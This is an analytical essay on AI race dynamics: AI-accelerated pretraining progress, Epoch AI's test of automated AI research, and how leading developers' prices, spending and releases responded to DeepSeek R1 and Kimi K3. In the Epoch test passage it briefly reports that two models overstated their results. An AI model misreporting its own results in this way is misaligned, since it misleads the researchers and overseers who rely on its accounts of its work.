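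OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

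overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a score of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. It also reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The company thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in training base models could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, a developer a few months ahead could make many of those advances before anyone else.

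Larger models and more computing power also improve the score, so faster progress does not prove that AI caused it. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) gives two signs of AI's contribution that are more direct. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Codex, the company's programming agent, also contributed to discoveries about how to train base models.

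Log-perplexity scores have important limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, though GPT-5.2 was much more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from training after the base model was finished, which log-perplexity does not capture. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden acceleration is partly an artifact of the measurements, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement problems explain the acceleration. He notes that an internal OpenAI model scores considerably better than GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's researchers may already have better help than any customer can buy.

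### Evidence that no developer has a runaway lead

AI still struggles to invent new training methods without human help. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported an Epoch AI test in which models had to discover a technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could design and run their own experiments, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

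GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the improvement that the human technique produced, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the technique, so their results are weak evidence of their ability to invent one.

The test covers only one invention, and human researchers who had not read the paper might well have failed to find it too. It also tests a harder skill than speeding up research. Owen and Bye acknowledge that AI can already write research software, create training data and improve a system when given a clear score to aim for. This kind of help could give a developer a valuable lead even if people still supplied the main ideas. But the result makes it unlikely that any model released by then could have kept improving itself without people.

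Epoch AI found similar limits when it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the models could not yet do the staff's jobs.

The close rankings of released models, which Sacks cited in 2025, are further evidence against a runaway lead. The rankings were still close in October 2026, after progress had sped up considerably, and Google was nearer to the frontier than at any time since February. However much AI was contributing to research, it had not put one company far ahead of the others.

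This evidence is weaker than it looks. All the leading developers use AI in their research, so they could all speed up without changing the order. The gap can also look small early on. In the earlier table, a developer that is four months behind trails by 9 percentage points in month 8 and by 59 in month 18. Close scores in 2026 therefore don't rule out a large gap later, but they do suggest that the benefits of AI-assisted research have so far been smaller than the ordinary differences between developers' latest releases.

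A developer has to decide how fast to go before it knows which view is right, and even a small chance of a very large prize can affect that decision. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that research will accelerate so much that the winner gains $3 trillion. In Gan's contest, a four-month head start raises its chance of winning by 7 percentage points, which would be worth $210 billion if the acceleration happened. At a 10 percent chance of acceleration, the head start is worth $21 billion, the same as in the contest for the $300 billion prize. A free copy of last season's model might not reduce that value.

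## What leading developers did after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 both came close to the best closed models of their time. If strong open models slow the leading developers down, what those developers did next should show some sign of it. The three views of cheap open models lead to different predictions.

| | Cheap open models calm the race | The precedents mislead | Open release speeds the race |
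|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices** | Fall toward the cost of running the models, even for the best ones | Fall for older levels of capability, but the best model stays expensive | Fall as more developers compete near the frontier |
| **Spending** | Falls, or grows more slowly | Keeps growing | Grows faster |
| **Release dates** | Move further apart | Stay on schedule | Move forward |
| **Market shares** | Leaders lose customers and revenue | Leaders lose easy work but earn more from hard work | Shares shift often and no lead is secure |

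Open models could calm the race even if spending rises. If developers would otherwise have doubled their spending, and open models limited the increase to 50 percent, the race would be calmer. A closed model that appears soon after an open one may also have been due anyway. Judging an open model's effect therefore requires knowing what developers were doing before its release.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

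R1 cost about 96 percent less per token than OpenAI's o1-preview. It was also far cheaper than closed models that didn't reason at length, such as GPT-4o, which cost $10 per million output tokens compared with $2.19 for R1.

Investors worried most about how little DeepSeek said it had spent on training. It reported spending $5.6 million on the base model, and a later paper put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000. Taboga cites Stanford estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If developers could train leading models so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

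On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost $600 billion in value that day, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1 percent, but the S&P 500 lost only 1.5 percent and Meta's shares rose. Investors were mainly betting that AI companies would buy fewer chips, not that they would stop competing.

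The technology companies soon announced higher spending. Google's parent, Alphabet, planned $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, when analysts had expected about $60 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century* (2025). Meta planned $65 billion, up from $39.2 billion. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reports that Zuckerberg argued Meta needed to spend this much to secure its lead in AI. AI News (2025) put the combined plans of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at $320 billion. They spent $416 billion that year, according to Platformonomics' quarterly tally, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

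On the day Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But OpenAI had said in December that it planned to launch it around the end of January, so R1 does not explain the date. Altman's post shows he wanted people to expect OpenAI to speed up, though he also had customers and investors to reassure.

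OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases came closer together from one era of models to the next. But the reasoning era began four months before R1, so Cloutier and colleagues' averages for each era can't show how much of the change came after R1.

R1 probably had more influence on OpenAI's decision to publish weights again. On January 31, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and the company released gpt-oss that August. Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 models in December and published training data and methods for some Nemotron models. Google also kept adding to its open Gemma models, but it had started that family in 2024, before R1.

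gpt-oss and Gemma are small, and some versions run on a consumer's own computer. OpenAI and Google kept their flagship models closed. Taboga compares them to software companies that supplied free products themselves while charging for the services around them. OpenAI and Google gave away models at a level where free alternatives already existed, and continued to compete with each other at the frontier.

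### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot charged half as much per output token for Kimi K3 as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about 130 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. The saving per finished task was therefore smaller than the difference in token prices. The table combines Taboga's figures for the whole index with the average cost per task from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its later report on Claude Opus 5.

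| | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the whole index | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K3** | $15 | $2,437 | $0.94 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | $30 | $3,443 | $1.04 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | $25 | $3,753 | $1.80 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | $50 | $5,631 | $2.75 |
| **GLM-5.2 (open)** | $4.40 | $712 | $0.32 |

K3 was 29 percent cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol over the whole index, but only 10 percent cheaper by average cost per task. It also produced tokens less than half as fast. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Sol and Fable 5.

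Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. Under the calming argument, hosting companies should then have undercut one another until the price approached the cost of running the model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. The license may be part of the reason, because it requires a hosting business whose group has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. K3 is also expensive to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips, so the $15 price may already have been fairly close to the cost.

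Within days of launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand over 48 hours had brought it close to the limit of its capacity. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) thought the company had underestimated demand for a model that needs so much computing power. A free model puts less pressure on closed developers when their customers can't find anyone with enough chips to run it.

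The stock market reaction also differed from the one after R1:

| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **S&P 500** | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| **Nasdaq 100** | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| **Nvidia** | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | Not listed | −35.1% |
| **MiniMax** | Not listed | −17.1% |

Z.ai had offered the best open model until K3 appeared. Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as a new competitor at existing prices, which hurt companies that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Shares of Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models but have large other businesses, fell by only about 1 percent. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell by 1.8 and 5 percent respectively. Investors apparently thought K3 would hurt other followers more than the leaders, which fits the theory of escaping competition.

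Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, eight days after K3's launch. In Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), it scored 61 on the index, compared with 57 for K3. Anthropic could not have trained the model in eight days, and Artificial Analysis had tested it before release. At most, K3 led Anthropic to launch a model that was almost ready. Taboga mentions speculation that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, but notes that no public evidence confirms it. If they do, a strong open release could change when customers get a new model without making anyone develop models faster.

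Within weeks of Kimi K3's release, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by 80 percent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent, both on July 30, 2026. It kept the flagship, Sol, at $30 per million output tokens until August 21, when it lowered the price to $20 in a promotion lasting at least three months, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

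OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July cuts to greater efficiency. It reports that Sol helped lower serving costs by 20 percent and increase token-generation efficiency by over 15 percent. Even if these gains compound, they reduce costs by only about 30 percent, compared with the 80 percent cut. Other improvements, which OpenAI mentions without giving figures, may explain some of the difference, but competition probably mattered too.

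Some of the competition came from closed models. On June 11, five weeks before K3, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. By August, customers were switching to cheaper Chinese models, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Several of these were much cheaper than K3. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Flash came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on complex programming tests and charged 28 cents for output that cost $25 from Opus. Some Chinese developers were raising their prices as demand grew, though, according to B360 (2026).

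These prices mostly fit Amodei's forecast that a given level of capability gets cheaper while the best model stays expensive. OpenAI says Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier for roughly 6 percent of the cost per task. Anthropic charged the same for Opus 5 as for Opus 4.8, even though the new model was much better. But OpenAI cut the price of Sol, its best model, by a third about six weeks after launch. That cut lends some support to the calming argument, though Sol still cost far more than most open models.

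The large technology companies did not cut their spending in response to K3. Later in July, Amazon raised its 2026 forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Google raised its range by $15 billion. In the October quarterly tally, Fitzgerald (2026) put the four companies' combined forecast at $720 to $740 billion, down slightly from July, mainly because Microsoft's outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The four spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta spent more cash than their businesses generated that quarter, but still expected to increase capital spending in 2027.

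### Who kept the customers

OpenRouter passes requests from software developers to many AI models. Developers can easily switch between models, so its records are an early sign of which ones they choose when they can compare prices. Taboga's estimates separate the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from all other models.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models of the top four US developers | Everything else | Top four's share |
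|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January 20, 2025** | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 0.19 trillion | 64% |
| **January 19, 2026** | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 2.88 trillion | 62% |
| **July 20, 2026** | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 44.81 trillion | 23% |

The market grew so fast that people used the top four developers' closed models nearly forty times as much as before, even though those developers' share of it fell by almost two-thirds.

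Almost all of the decline in the top four's share came after January 2026. In the year after R1, use of the top four's models and use of all the others both grew roughly 14- or 15-fold, so R1 had little visible effect on shares in its first year. In the next six months, use of the top four's models nearly tripled, while use of the others grew more than 15-fold. K3 can't have caused much of that drop in share, because it came out only four days before the last week in the table. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but they think GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic successful.

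Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, even though open models achieved about 90 percent of their performance and were much cheaper. Taboga reports that closed models cost around six times as much on average, but the prices given, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, imply a ratio of about eight. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching to open models where possible could save about $25 billion a year worldwide.

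The 80 percent isn't directly comparable with Taboga's 62 to 64 percent because it covers all closed models, not just four companies' models. But it suggests that many customers would rather pay extra than switch. Some want a supplier they can hold responsible, and others have built their software around one model. When the savings are large enough, a company may still switch completely. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

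OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription, companies that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That is about 280 trillion a week, almost five times OpenRouter's total in July. They say this was twice what OpenAI sold directly to software developers in late March, which means OpenAI handled about 140 trillion tokens a week for those customers alone. That is more than ten times what all four leading developers handled through OpenRouter in July.

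A developer can also lose most of its share of tokens and still receive most of the money. If prices were still $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for the others, closed models would account for about 93 percent of spending with 64 percent of tokens, and about 71 percent with 23 percent of tokens. The real figures will be different, because prices have changed and some of the other models are closed too. Anthropic's revenue, for example, kept growing rapidly in the third quarter of 2026, despite K3 and the price cuts.

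Many companies divide their work between expensive and cheap models. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models eventually to handle 95 percent of business requests, while the rest might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. That 5 percent could still be lucrative if it included the hardest and most valuable work.

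### Whether open models caused the changes

The large technology companies were increasing their spending rapidly before R1. The table covers the same four companies. Its 2023 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and those for later years come from other editions of the tally.

| | Capital spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | $155 billion | |
| **2024** | About $250 billion | 61% |
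| **2025** | $416 billion | 67% |
| **2026 (forecast)** | $720–740 billion | 73–78% |

Capital spending grew slightly faster each year, with no obvious break after R1. Epoch AI estimates that large technology companies' capital spending grew about 72 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Some of the 2025 plans also came before R1. Microsoft, for example, announced on January 3 that it would spend about $80 billion in its financial year. K3 also cannot explain why the four companies' combined forecast for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to about $700 billion in April.

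Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of racing. The same data center can train a new model, answer ChatGPT users or run an open model for a bank. When tokens become cheaper, people use more of them, so cheap open models can increase spending on computers even if nobody tries harder to reach the frontier first. Research spending is a better measure. OpenAI's research spending more than doubled in 2025, which makes it unlikely that R1 led the company to cut back. But its revenue more than tripled that year, so it had much more money to spend.

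The share prices are even weaker evidence. Taboga chose the dates for each comparison partly by reading market commentary, and other news affected prices at the same time. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor companies and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. This news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the falls don't even set an upper limit on the effect of each release.

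*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, measuring how US government bond yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Long-term yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. This difference was fairly robust, but in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

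Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. For example, they may think open models will spread the gains more widely or lead more companies to borrow to buy their own computers. We couldn't infer from either belief whether OpenAI or Anthropic slowed down. Björkegren also has to assume that developers don't time their releases around other events that affect bonds.

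The two episodes show that a strong open model doesn't necessarily make leading developers stop spending or releasing models. But we can't tell from them whether the developers would have moved faster without it, because nobody can observe what they would have spent without R1. The four companies increased their capital spending by 67 percent in 2025. Open models slowed them considerably if the increase would otherwise have been 90 percent, but sped them up if it would have been only 40 percent.
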